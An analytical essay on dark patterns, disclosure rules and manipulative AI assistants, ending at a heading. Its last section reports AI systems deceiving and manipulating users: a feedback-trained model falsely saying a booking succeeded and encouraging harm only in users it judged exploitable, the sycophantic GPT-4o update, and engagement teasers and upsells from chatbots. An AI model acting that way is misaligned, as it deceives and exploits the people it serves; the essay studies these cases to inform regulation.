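# Does low recognition of dark patterns mean that disclosure rules will fail against manipulative AI assistants, including for users with ADHD?

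## Dark patterns, disclosure rules and the inference to be judged

A dark pattern, which some writers call deceptive design, steers, pressures or deceives users into choices they might not make if informed and free to choose. Familiar examples come from shopping sites, cookie banners and subscriptions. Researchers have spent more than a decade cataloguing and counting dark patterns and testing whether people notice them, and have found that people mostly do not.

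AI assistants can steer the people who talk to them, and so can AI companions, the chatbots people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. One remedy is a disclosure rule, which requires a company to tell users what they are dealing with. But if people overlook a misleading button, a sceptic may doubt that a notice about a misleading conversation will help them much, especially if they have ADHD.

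### Brignull's list and its successors

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. In *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull (2023) recalls drafting a conference talk on the subject that May. Brignull originally defined a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things", such as buying insurance with another purchase, and published a list of named types on darkpatterns.org. The list had twelve types by 2018 and sixteen after a revision in 2023.

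Confirmshaming, one of the twelve, is wording the refusal so that the user feels bad about choosing it. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, found shops that offered a discount in return for an email address and labelled the option to decline "No thanks, I hate saving money". Hidden costs are charges that appear only when the customer is about to pay. One florist's site added a $2.99 "Care & Handling" fee at the last step of the checkout.

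Brignull used the name "roach motel" for a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) describe how Stamps.com made customers phone during business hours to close an account and mentioned this only in its FAQ. Another dark pattern is the trick question, as in a 2010 sign-up form for *Wired* magazine with four rows of checkboxes, where a tick meant yes to marketing in the first and third rows and no in the second and fourth. One person's losses can be modest. The British charity Citizens Advice surveyed more than 2,000 adults, and deceptive.design's *Chapter 22* puts their losses on unwanted subscriptions at £50 to £100 a year.

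Brignull chose the names to be memorable and, in deceptive.design's *Part 3*, calls the early list a "rallying cry" that was never a rigorous classification. Academics set about building one. Gray and colleagues gathered 118 examples, mostly from social media and designers' blogs, and found that Brignull's types mixed up contexts, strategies and outcomes. They regrouped them under five strategies:

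- nagging, which interrupts the user again and again with the same request
- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays relevant information
- interface interference, which favours some options over others on the screen
- forced action, which demands one thing before allowing another

The roach motel went under obstruction and hidden costs under sneaking.

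Mathur and colleagues built a crawler to measure how common dark patterns were on shopping sites. It went through about 11,000 sites as a buyer would, adding products to the basket and going to the checkout, and the researchers sorted the text it collected. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, roughly one in nine, and divided them into 15 types. The true number must be higher, because the crawler collected only text and missed tricks that rely on colour or layout.

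By then regulators were also writing taxonomies, often giving old types new names. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten academic and official lists into 64 types on three levels, from broad strategies to specific screen arrangements. It removed nagging from the top level and added social engineering, which includes false urgency and claims about what other shoppers are buying. The lists keep growing, with 68 types in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

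The names of dark patterns matter less for judging disclosure than the characteristics that different patterns can share. Mathur and colleagues proposed five such characteristics, and *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) added a sixth, disparate treatment, mainly to cover games.

| Characteristic | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Makes one choice harder or less visible than another | A large button accepts cookies; the refusal sits on another page |
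| Covert | Hides the way it influences the user | A decoy option makes a dearer one look like a bargain |
| Deceptive | Creates a false belief | A countdown timer restarts when it reaches zero |
| Information hiding | Conceals or delays facts the user needs | A handling fee appears on the last page of the checkout |
| Restrictive | Removes choices the user ought to have | Customers can subscribe online but cannot cancel online |
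| Disparate treatment | Puts one group of users at a disadvantage | Players with money can pay to skip the hard parts of a game |

Only some dark patterns depend on the user's ignorance. Confirmshaming is asymmetric, but Mathur and colleagues do not count it as covert, since anyone can see what the wording is for. A decoy, by contrast, is covert. The economist Dan Ariely showed 200 students one of two subscription pages for *The Economist*. On one page, as Brignull recounts, print alone cost the same as print and web together. Almost nobody should want print alone at that price, yet including it raised the share choosing the combined subscription from 32% to 84%. The students could see every fact about the offers except why the print-only option was there.

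Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar describe a dispute among philosophers over whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence, while Allen Wood and Robert Noggle allow that it can be open, as when someone offers an incentive that the other person cannot resist. If manipulation must be covert, a user who fully understands what is going on is no longer being manipulated, so exposing the manipulation seems to end it. On the other view, a person can fully understand the tactic and still be manipulated by it.

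Lawmakers have mostly defined dark patterns without regard to whether users notice them. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on a user's autonomy or choice, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator can therefore forbid a design outright, whereas a disclosure rule leaves the design in place and adds information.

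### Three kinds of disclosure

What information it adds varies a good deal, and people who argue about "disclosure" often have different notices in mind.

An identity disclosure is a notice that tells users they are dealing with an AI system, such as "You are chatting with an AI, not a person." A reminder is the same notice repeated during use, for example every three hours.

A sponsorship disclosure tells users that someone has paid for or promoted a product or message, for example, "The maker of these headphones paid for this recommendation." These disclosures are often missing on older media. Mathur and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that most affiliate marketing (where the person recommending a product earns a commission) on YouTube and Pinterest carried no disclosure.

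An intent disclosure tells users what the system is trying to get them to do or believe, and how. An example is "This assistant is trying to sell you the annual plan and will stress what you lose by waiting." This type of disclosure comes closest of the three to giving users what psychologists call persuasion knowledge, the awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how.

A notice that an assistant is an AI can be true without telling users that it is steering them. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year already knows that it is software. If a test found that such an identity notice changed nothing, that would be weak evidence against notices that disclose an intent to influence the user. Similarly, evidence that sponsorship labels on advertisements work would not show that it works to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

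### The inference

ADHD, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, is a neurodevelopmental condition marked by inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity, in a mix that varies from person to person. It begins in childhood and often continues into adulthood. Mildner, Fidel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD*, suspected that ADHD might matter because social media rely heavily on designs that grab and hold attention, such as autoplaying videos. Earlier research had also linked ADHD traits to more time on smartphones, and ADHD itself to more addictive behaviour around video games.

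The pessimistic argument about disclosure can now be set out in full.

1. People seldom notice manipulative interfaces.
2. The same holds for manipulation by chatbots.
3. Disclosure protects people only by making them notice.
4. Either disclosure does not make them notice, or noticing does not change what they do.

Therefore disclosure will not protect users from manipulative AI assistants and companions, and it will protect users with ADHD least of all.

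The general conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. If disclosure can work only by getting people to notice manipulation, and it either fails to do that or does it to no effect, then disclosure fails, however good or bad people are at spotting manipulation by themselves. The findings on recognition can enter only as evidence for the fourth premise. They are odd evidence for it, because the first premise is plausible mostly because people failed to notice manipulative elements when nobody had told them to look, and a disclosure rule changes that condition.

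Low unaided recognition of dark patterns can be a reason for disclosure, because a notice may supply the information that users lack. Fake countdown timers are an example. Mathur and colleagues found 393 timers and established that 157 of them were deceptive, but they had to send their crawler back to the sites every four hours for five days to do so. A shopper who visits once cannot tell whether a timer is fake. An honest line under the timer, saying that the offer will still be there tomorrow, would give the shopper that information.

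There is some evidence that clearly visible facts change decisions. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran an experiment with 3,777 participants in 2021, and Brignull reports that hiding information about an offer doubled the acceptance rate compared with a neutral design that showed it. That information was about a product, though, and it is less obvious what people should do with a statement that someone is trying to influence them.

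People may miss dark patterns because they barely read screens at all, in which case they will miss disclosure notices too. This is a stronger argument for pessimism than the recognition figures alone. Brignull was an expert witness in a case against Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. Anyone who clicked "Create Account" on its sign-up page gave up the right to take the company to court, and the notice of this sat below the button in smaller, fainter type than most of the page. According to Intuit's own data, fewer than 0.55% of users clicked the relevant link during four months of 2019. Many people may have read the notice without clicking, so the figure does not measure how many saw it. Still, the judge found that a reasonable consumer would be less likely to notice text so much fainter than the rest. The case is evidence against notices designed by a company that benefits when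 they go unread, but much weaker evidence against prominent ones.

Disclosure looks promising if people fail to recognize dark patterns because they lack information. It looks weak if they are not paying attention, unless the notice itself can get their attention. A recognition score alone does not show which cause is responsible.

The second half of the fourth premise, that noticing may change nothing, concerns people who do notice, so low recognition has no bearing on it. *All in one stroke?* (2021), a short paper on interventions against dark patterns, proposes finding out which designs users experience as unrecognisable and which as irresistible before choosing a remedy. A notice has an obvious use when people don't recognise a design, but when they find it irresistible, the notice tells them what they already know. The florist's customer, for example, can read the handling fee but has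 already chosen the flowers and typed in an address, and would rather pay $2.99 than start again elsewhere.

The two remaining premises are also open to doubt. A confirmshaming button shows the same words to everyone, so researchers can show people the button beside a neutral version and ask which is which. A chatbot writes new sentences for each user, and whether people are better or worse at noticing pressure in that form would have to be tested on chatbots. The premise that disclosure works only through noticing may be wrong too, since a firm that has to announce a sales tactic may prefer to drop it. Brignull hoped that naming and shaming companies would get rid of deceptive patterns, but concedes that it did not work and that things got worse. However, publicity from a campaigner is a weaker threat than a statement that the company itself must show each customer, so that failure does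 not settle whether a duty to disclose would restrain companies.

A disclosure protects a user only if they see the notice, understand that it applies to what they are reading at that moment, and then act differently. Suppose someone types goodbye to an AI companion and it replies that it will be lonely without them. An identity notice appeared when the conversation opened two hours earlier. The user may have scrolled past it. They may have read it but not connected it with this message, which feels like affection rather than a technique for keeping them online. Or they may make the connection and stay anyway because they are enjoying themselves.

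A disclosure notice can fail at several steps, and the losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 users in 100 see a notice, half of those connect it with the message in front of them, and half of those then leave when they otherwise would have stayed. The notice has protected 15 people. A critic who says that disclosure "will not protect" users might mean that the figure is zero, that 15 is too few, or that a ban on such messages would have protected nearly all of them. Each claim needs separate evidence. Experiments that compare people who got a notice with people who did not can address the first two. Recognition studies cannot settle any of the three, because most don't show participants a notice.

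The claim about ADHD also assumes that at least one of the three steps fails more often for people with the condition. Inattention might make a notice easier to miss, and impulsivity might make it harder to act on, but these are guesses based on the symptoms of ADHD. Symptoms are a poor guide to what people do when they see a particular screen, and someone with ADHD may have had years of practice at managing distraction.

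## Measuring whether people notice manipulative interfaces and whether noticing helps

How many people notice a dark pattern depends heavily on how researchers ask. Researchers can wait for participants to bring it up or ask whether anything on the screen looks manipulative, and they can accept a simple yes or require a description. Of two surveys that made these choices differently, one seems to show that people fail to notice dark patterns, and the other seems to show that they are fairly good at spotting them.

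### What two surveys counted as recognition

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, recorded ten minutes of use in each of 240 popular free apps from the Google Play Store and searched the recordings for dark patterns. They found at least one in 95% of the apps, and an average of 7.4 per app. Their definition was broad. They counted any design that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user, whatever the designer had intended, including a request for the user's location with a more prominent "accept" button. Two researchers classified the designs together, because the team had found that experts also overlook dark patterns in recordings.

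They then ran an online survey with 589 people, telling them only that they would evaluate the user experience of some apps. Each participant watched three 30-second videos, two showing an app with a dark pattern and one showing a Lego game without one. After each video, participants rated the app and could explain their rating. On the next page, the researchers asked whether they had spotted any "malicious design", which they defined as an interface crafted to trick or manipulate users.

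For the apps with dark patterns, 25% of the answers were yes, 20% were "not sure" and 55% were no. These answers measure prompted recognition, and the scoring was lenient because a yes counted whatever the participant had in mind. At the end of the survey, the researchers showed the dark patterns to everyone who had answered yes or "not sure", and only 24% of them said this was what they had spotted. By that standard, about 11% of all answers reflected correct recognition.

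Unaided recognition was even lower. Of the 366 participants who explained their ratings, 7% mentioned anything like a dark pattern. This measure can undercount recognition, because someone who dislikes a pop-up may have more important things to say about the app. It also isn't purely unaided, since participants had already been asked about malicious design by the time they saw the second video. Di Geronimo and colleagues found that people were more attentive after the first app.

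A "no" doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to see the design. One of the games made players watch an advertisement before they could continue, which nobody could miss, but one participant said afterwards that this is so common "that we just do not consider it any more". Only 14% of participants flagged the dark pattern in a shopping app that added insurance to the order by default, compared with 26% to 30% for the other four apps.

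Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, got much higher figures from 406 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnic origin. The researchers showed them still images of ten interfaces, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each. They asked participants whether they noticed any design element that might influence their behaviour, and warned them that not every image contained one. Participants had to describe what they noticed, and the researchers marked each description right, partly right or wrong.

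Even with this stricter marking, 59% of participants identified the dark patterns in at least five of the nine images, and a quarter did so in at least seven. Recognition varied widely between images. After explaining each design, the researchers asked participants whether it was likely to influence them. The last column of the table gives the average answer for each design, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

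| Dark patterns in the image | Right | Partly right | Likely to influence me |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand and limited-time messages | 84% | 11% | 0.39 |
| Confirmshaming | 71% | 2% | −0.85 |
| Hidden information, false hierarchy (one option stands out) | 54% | 4% | −0.49 |
| Loss-gain framing (benefits without risks), confirmshaming | 53% | 19% | −0.03 |
| Autoplay | 49% | 11% | 0.72 |
| Trick question, preselected option | 40% | 9% | −0.14 |
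| Preselected option, loss-gain framing | 38% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Hidden information, trick question | 16% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Bundled consent (one click, several permissions), forced consent | 14% | 36% | 0.36 |

The two lowest-scoring designs probably scored badly for different reasons. Users can spot hidden information only if they know what should be there. Forced consent openly requires users to accept the terms or do without the service, but Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues suggest that users have grown used to it. A disclosure could supply the hidden information but would add little to the consent screen. Recognition of forced consent also depended heavily on the marking, at 14% without the partly right answers and 50% with them.

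Together, the surveys support the claim that people seldom notice dark patterns unprompted, though the main evidence is an indirect measure from one survey. They don't support the claim for prompted recognition, which is moderate. On average, 47% of participants in the British survey described a dark pattern correctly, and they had little time to do it.

Nobody in either survey was using the product. Di Geronimo and colleagues thought that watching a video might make dark patterns harder to spot than in real life, and some participants complained that they could not grasp an app's purpose in thirty seconds. But participants only had to inspect the screen, without also trying to book a room or get back to a game, which may have made the patterns easier to spot. Some dark patterns are also hard to show in a picture. The roach motel, for instance, becomes obvious only when someone tries to leave.

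### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A recognition rate alone does not show how well people can tell manipulative screens from neutral ones, because someone who flags every screen will "recognise" every dark pattern. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of manipulative screens that people flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of neutral screens that they flag.

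The theory assumes that each screen strikes the viewer as more or less suspicious. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and the curve for manipulative screens sits higher on the scale than the curve for neutral ones. The viewer says yes whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

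d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60%, −0.25 for 40% and −1.64 for 5%.

Suppose two groups of people each flag 60% of manipulative screens. The first group also flags 40% of neutral screens, so its d′ is 0.25 + 0.25, or about 0.5. The second flags only 5% of neutral screens, so its d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. Both groups would have the same recognition rate in a headline, but if they saw a manipulative screen next to a neutral one and had to say which was which, the first group would be right about 64% of the time and the second about 91%.

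This calculation is possible for Di Geronimo and colleagues' survey because it included a Lego game without dark patterns. Participants said yes to 24.5% of the videos with dark patterns and 4.9% of the Lego videos, which gives a d′ of 0.96. If "not sure" also counts as a yes, hits rise to 44.7% and false alarms to 13.4%, which gives a d′ of 0.97. The recognition rate nearly doubles, but participants' measured ability to tell the two kinds of app apart stays almost the same.

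The calculation is rough. It pools different people and apps, relies on a single neutral app that always came last, and counts people who flagged the wrong thing as correct. Still, a d′ of about 1 would let someone pick the manipulative app out of a pair three times in four, which is well short of expertise but much better than the 25% figure suggests. That figure was so low partly because participants hesitated to call a design malicious. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also showed one neutral image but did not report a false alarm rate for it, so their higher recognition rates could reflect better detection, greater readiness to say yes, or both.

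Disclosure notices could change either people's sensitivity or their threshold. A general warning that a site may contain manipulative designs might only lower the threshold, so people would catch more dark patterns but also suspect more honest designs, much as in the recalculation with the "not sure" answers. A notice that points to a particular element, or supplies the missing fact, could raise sensitivity. People who keep getting warnings about harmless screens will also learn to ignore the warnings.

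### Whether people who notice avoid the trap

In the British survey, people who spotted more dark patterns thought they were slightly less likely to fall for them. Each additional image a participant got right was associated with a total influence rating 0.58 points lower, on a scale spanning 36 points. Someone who got all nine right would score about five points below someone who got none. Noticing may not be the cause of this difference, because people who distrust companies may both look harder for tricks and be less easily persuaded to buy.

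Some designs still influenced people who recognised them. Participants spotted messages about high demand more often than any other design, but on average still thought these messages would influence them. They gave autoplay the highest influence rating, and it was the only design they found acceptable on average. The participant whose words gave the paper its title was aware of most manipulative practices, but admitted to still being manipulated when streaming videos and booking accommodation.

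Resignation may be one reason. Maier and Harr (2020) held focus groups and interviews for *Dark design patterns*. Participants were moderately aware of these techniques and called several of them sneaky. They blamed businesses for the dark patterns but felt they could hardly avoid them altogether because they depended on the services.

All this evidence is self-reported, and there is reason to distrust it. Participants in the British survey worried more about other people being manipulated than about being manipulated themselves. On average, they also denied that the image with hidden information and a false hierarchy would influence them. An experiment on actual choices suggests that people may be too confident that false hierarchies don't affect them.

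Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, recruited people in the UK to evaluate the website of an invented investment product called BeanStocks. When participants thought they had finished, a pop-up offered them the chance to invest a minimum of £10. Some saw a neutral offer with a green button to proceed and a red one to reject. Others saw the same offer with only the reject button changed, to pale grey. Further groups saw a confirmshaming version or a roach motel. Across 2,252 complete responses, the grey button was the most effective of the three dark patterns. Participants who saw it had all the facts, since the button was still visible and the wording was the same as in the neutral offer.

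The confirmshaming version had a weaker effect. It raised acceptance at the first click, but the effect faded when participants reached a page that asked for payment, so an extra step can protect people who noticed nothing. In the British survey, people recognised confirmshaming easily and thought it the design least likely to influence them. Self-reports and behaviour therefore matched more closely for confirmshaming than for the faded button, though the two studies used different screens and products.

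In *Shining a light on dark patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared gentle pressure with pressure that is hard to miss. They told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. According to Zac and colleagues, the plan was free for six months and then billed monthly. The mild version, as Brignull describes it in *Deceptive Patterns*, highlighted the accept button as recommended and put the refusal behind "Other options", which led to more choices. The aggressive version had more screens and a countdown that kept people from skipping ahead.

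Di Geronimo and colleagues report that 11% of participants accepted the plan without dark patterns, 26% with mild ones and 42% with aggressive ones. Participants found the aggressive design particularly annoying, yet more of them accepted the plan with it than with the mild design, which did much less to spoil their experience.

That result counts against the idea that visible manipulation defeats itself. It does not show that noticing is useless, because the aggressive version was stronger as well as more visible. Some people may have signed up just to stop the screens, and the sign-up rate might have been higher than 42% if the screens had not annoyed people. A company that wants customers to return might prefer the mild version, which more than doubled sign-ups without upsetting people much. Zac and colleagues also question the figures because participants hardly responded to the price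 of the plan, which suggests that some did not believe they would have to pay.

The evidence that dark patterns work goes beyond this experiment. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) conclude that dark patterns have a significant effect on behaviour consistently across experiments, though its size varies widely. The effect of noticing them is harder to isolate, and requires experiments in which only some participants get a notice.

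### Experiments with warnings and prompts

Experiments of this kind need a sensible measure of success. In a 2024 study included in the reading list on Brignull's website, Elaheh Jafari and Julita Vassileva examined why people install an app even after learning that it contains manipulative designs. Some of them may have decided that the app was worth it. If so, they made an informed choice, and it would be a mistake to count the installation as a failure of the information.

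Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues avoided this problem in *The transaction test*. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how many euros it was worth to them for a company not to sell their data. Later they offered each person two entertainment packages that were identical except that one was cheaper and passed data to third parties. They set the discount €2.50 below the person's valuation. Someone who valued data protection at €4 would save only €1.50 by giving it up, so the cheaper package was a bad deal by their own valuation. Participants earned more if they chose in line with their valuation.

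The researchers tested three dark patterns. The first hid the information about data protection behind three dots that people had to click. The second added an emotional sales message, and the third combined that message with a picture chosen to suit the participant's personality, such as a group of friends for an extrovert. Among people who had an incentive to think about their choice, 38% chose against their own valuation on a neutral page and 47% did so with a dark pattern. Hiding information had the largest effect, adding 12 percentage points.

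Some participants then saw a summary of their selection and had to confirm or change it. This made almost no difference, since 47% still chose against their valuation. One version of the summary page also said that the company had collected the user's data and used it to personalise the offer. Compared with the personalised offer alone, that version reduced bad choices by 0.1 percentage points among people who had time to think and by 3.5 points among people under time pressure, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

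This is the most discouraging result so far for disclosure, but it has limits. The sentence about personal data is only part of an intent disclosure. People learned from it how the company had prepared the offer, but not that the offer was steering them towards the worse of two packages. They also saw it after they had chosen, so it could help only if they reversed their decision. A notice shown beside the offer might or might not work better.

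The estimates are also imprecise. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way for each comparison. That is narrow enough to show that the confirmation page did not undo most of the 12-point effect of hidden information. But for hurried people who saw the sentence about personal data, the result is consistent with anything from no benefit to one large enough to cancel the whole 5.5-point effect of personalisation.

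Other interventions have done better, though in weaker tests. *Dark patterns in online shopping* reports an experiment in a hypothetical shop that tested three interventions from behavioural science against four dark patterns. When researchers compared separate groups, some interventions worked better than others, and the results depended on the dark pattern. All three reduced impulse buying when the same people were compared before and after. A before-and-after comparison can overstate an intervention's effect, because people may buy less the second time for unrelated reasons or because they guess what the researchers hope to see.

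A warning can also point out specific dark patterns on a page. In *Understanding the Impact of Dark Pattern Detection on Online Users*, Wood (2023) built a browser extension that highlights advertisements disguised as ordinary content and displays a notification when a site adds hidden costs or puts an unrequested item in the basket. Forty people installed it and attempted five tasks. Completion rates for the three tasks with disguised advertisements ranged from 87.5% to 92.5%. Everyone had the extension, so the study doesn't show how many would have completed the tasks without it.

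In the two remaining tasks in Wood's study, which are more informative about notices, participants had to look out for the notification, but only 72.5% reported seeing it in one task and 82.5% in the other. Either the extension sometimes failed or people missed a message they were expecting. Repeated warnings may be even less effective. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues point out that users get used to warnings and soon stop responding, so designers have to keep changing them.

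These experiments make it unlikely that a brief, late notice will neutralise a strong dark pattern, though none of them supports the claim that noticing changes nothing. Dark patterns also misled people who were paying close attention to the choice. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, careful participants took 144 seconds on average to choose, against 24 seconds for hurried ones, and made fewer bad choices on every kind of page. But dark patterns raised the careful group's error rate by 9 points, compared with 5 or 6 for the hurried group. The researchers suspect that hurry alone had already led many people to make the bad choices that a dark pattern would otherwise have caused.

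### Who is more susceptible

There is only weak evidence that the groups best at noticing dark patterns are also the hardest to manipulate, as they should be if noticing reliably protected people. In the British survey, members of Generation Z spotted about one more dark pattern out of nine than people in their late fifties and older, and people with at most a high school diploma spotted 0.8 fewer than those with a bachelor's degree or vocational training. But neither age nor education predicted how likely people thought they were to be influenced. Di Geronimo and colleagues found no differences in recognition by age or education, although people who already knew about dark patterns did better.

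Experiments that measured behaviour have produced different results on whether less educated people are more susceptible to dark patterns. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that they were more susceptible to milder ones. Zac and colleagues expected to confirm this with BeanStocks, but found that neither education nor income significantly changed how strongly the dark patterns worked. Financial literacy did not help either. In some analyses, people who knew more about finance were slightly more susceptible by the time they reached the payment page, perhaps because they were more interested in an investment product.

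Older participants were slightly more susceptible to confirmshaming and to the faded reject button, but less susceptible to the roach motel. Zac and colleagues suggest that the roach motel exploits impatience, and older people in their sample were more patient. The estimates for separate age groups were imprecise, and the oldest group was less affected by the faded button than the next-oldest group.

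The experiment shows that dark patterns also affect people who are neither poor nor badly educated, but it doesn't prove that everyone is equally susceptible. Detecting a difference between groups takes many more participants than detecting that a dark pattern works at all, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between income groups even with 2,252 participants. The participants had also signed up with an online research platform and were somewhat better off than the UK population.

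In *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, Rossi, Carli and colleagues distinguish between how likely a design is to influence someone and how badly that person suffers if it does. Two people may be equally likely to click through to a £10 investment, but the loss hurts more if one of them needed the money for food. Rossi and colleagues also doubt that disclosure is the right remedy for groups thought to understand less, because it gives them more to read, and people faced with too much information may take in even less.

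People's circumstances can matter as much as the group they belong to. On Bogliacino and colleagues' neutral page, time pressure raised the share of bad choices from 38% to 45%, nearly as much as a dark pattern did among people who were not in a hurry. Anyone can be in a hurry, and the same person may be easier to steer on a crowded train than at a desk.

Schilling and Sergeeva (2026), in *Dark Patterns to Nudge Them All?*, developed a theory of how personality traits affect susceptibility to dark patterns and tested it in a preregistered experiment with 964 people. They reasoned that traits known to influence harmful buying, such as impulse purchases, might matter here too. In the BeanStocks experiment, however, Zac and colleagues found that participants' tendency to buy on impulse did not significantly predict who clicked to accept the offer. This is a small reason not to assume that such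 traits matter, but it doesn't show whether dark patterns sway impulsive people more than others.

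## Finding manipulation that a model produces in conversation

The participants in those experiments only saw designs that a person had made, such as the pale grey reject button for BeanStocks. But a chatbot can pressure someone to stay, spend or agree even if nobody at the company wrote the reply or asked for anything like it.

### How training produces pressure that nobody wrote

A language model could reply to any message in many ways, some more probable than others, and companies change these probabilities in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company has the model respond to a prompt, scores the responses with "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Scores can come from users, such as when they click a thumbs-up, or from a reward model, a second model that predicts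 what people would approve of. OpenAI also scores responses for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight it gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

In engagement optimisation, the score tracks approval, time spent, messages sent or return visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion app's model answers 95% of goodbyes with a plain farewell and the other 5% with a hook, such as "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you". The farewell gets another message from 10% of users, and the hook gets one from 60%. The company collects the replies that users responded to and trains the model to imitate them. If the model copies this collection exactly, then

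new share = old share × response rate ÷ average response rate

The average response rate starts at 12.5%, so the hook's share rises from 5% to 24% after one round, then to 65% and 92% after the next two. The hook can spread without anyone having thought of it, as long as it turns up occasionally and scores better than the alternative. If the score is a thumbs-up, flattery can spread in the same way. Real training is less crude, because companies mix in other rewards and usually limit how far the model can drift from its starting point.

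Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a loop of this kind on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

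In another setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or theft and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them, which it learned to do. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same problem in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

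Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reran the drugs-and-theft setting with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model saw a short background text about each user, which might hint that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the others. If a real assistant did this, 98% of users would have no manipulation to report, however observant they were.

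The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. The researchers wrote the rules that simulated users followed when they rewarded bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the setting involving advice on harmful actions was unrealistic. They trained the model on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. The experiment did not test what happens when a company optimises for return visits over months.

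A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

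OpenAI's update had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). A blog post by Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was an early assessment, and because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

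OpenAI's sycophantic update is better evidence about detection. Before the release, the automated tests gave good results and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because it had helped to cause it.

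Later research suggests that flattery is not the only concern. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, cites 2025 work by Liang and colleagues. They found that training on human ratings can push models to recommend products even when the models have access to negative or uncertain information about them. The report also shows ChatGPT ending an answer with a teaser, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", so the user has to send another message to get the rest. Optimising for engagement would be expected to produce teasers like this, but the example doesn't establish that it produced this one.

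### Instructions, characters and buttons

A pushy reply can come from the model's training, but it can also come from the operator, the company that offers the chatbot. The operator can ask for such replies in the system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that users normally do not see. For example, the prompt might tell the model to mention the premium plan whenever someone wants to leave. The wording of each reply would still vary, but a regulator could ask to see the written instruction.

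On some companion apps, users write the characters. A boyfriend character on Character.ai may act clingy because its creator wanted him to be jealous. Some users want that, and Joshi and colleagues accept that people may choose such role play. They object more to apps that make simulated emotion the default.

The interface around the chat can also use ordinary tricks. ChatGPT has shown a pop-up suggesting a break after long use. Its large black button read "Keep chatting", while the option to leave was small text reading "This was helpful", which did not make clear that it ended the session. Replika, a companion app, rewards people who log in on consecutive days. Researchers can study these designs with the screenshots and surveys they already use for shopping sites, because a button looks the same whatever the model writes.

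Some cases combine a company's design choices with text the model generates in conversation. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid plan to view. When the user could not open them, the chatbot suggested that "maybe someday" they would upgrade together. The company had built the paywall, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it had also asked for the follow-up message or the model came up with it.

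### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

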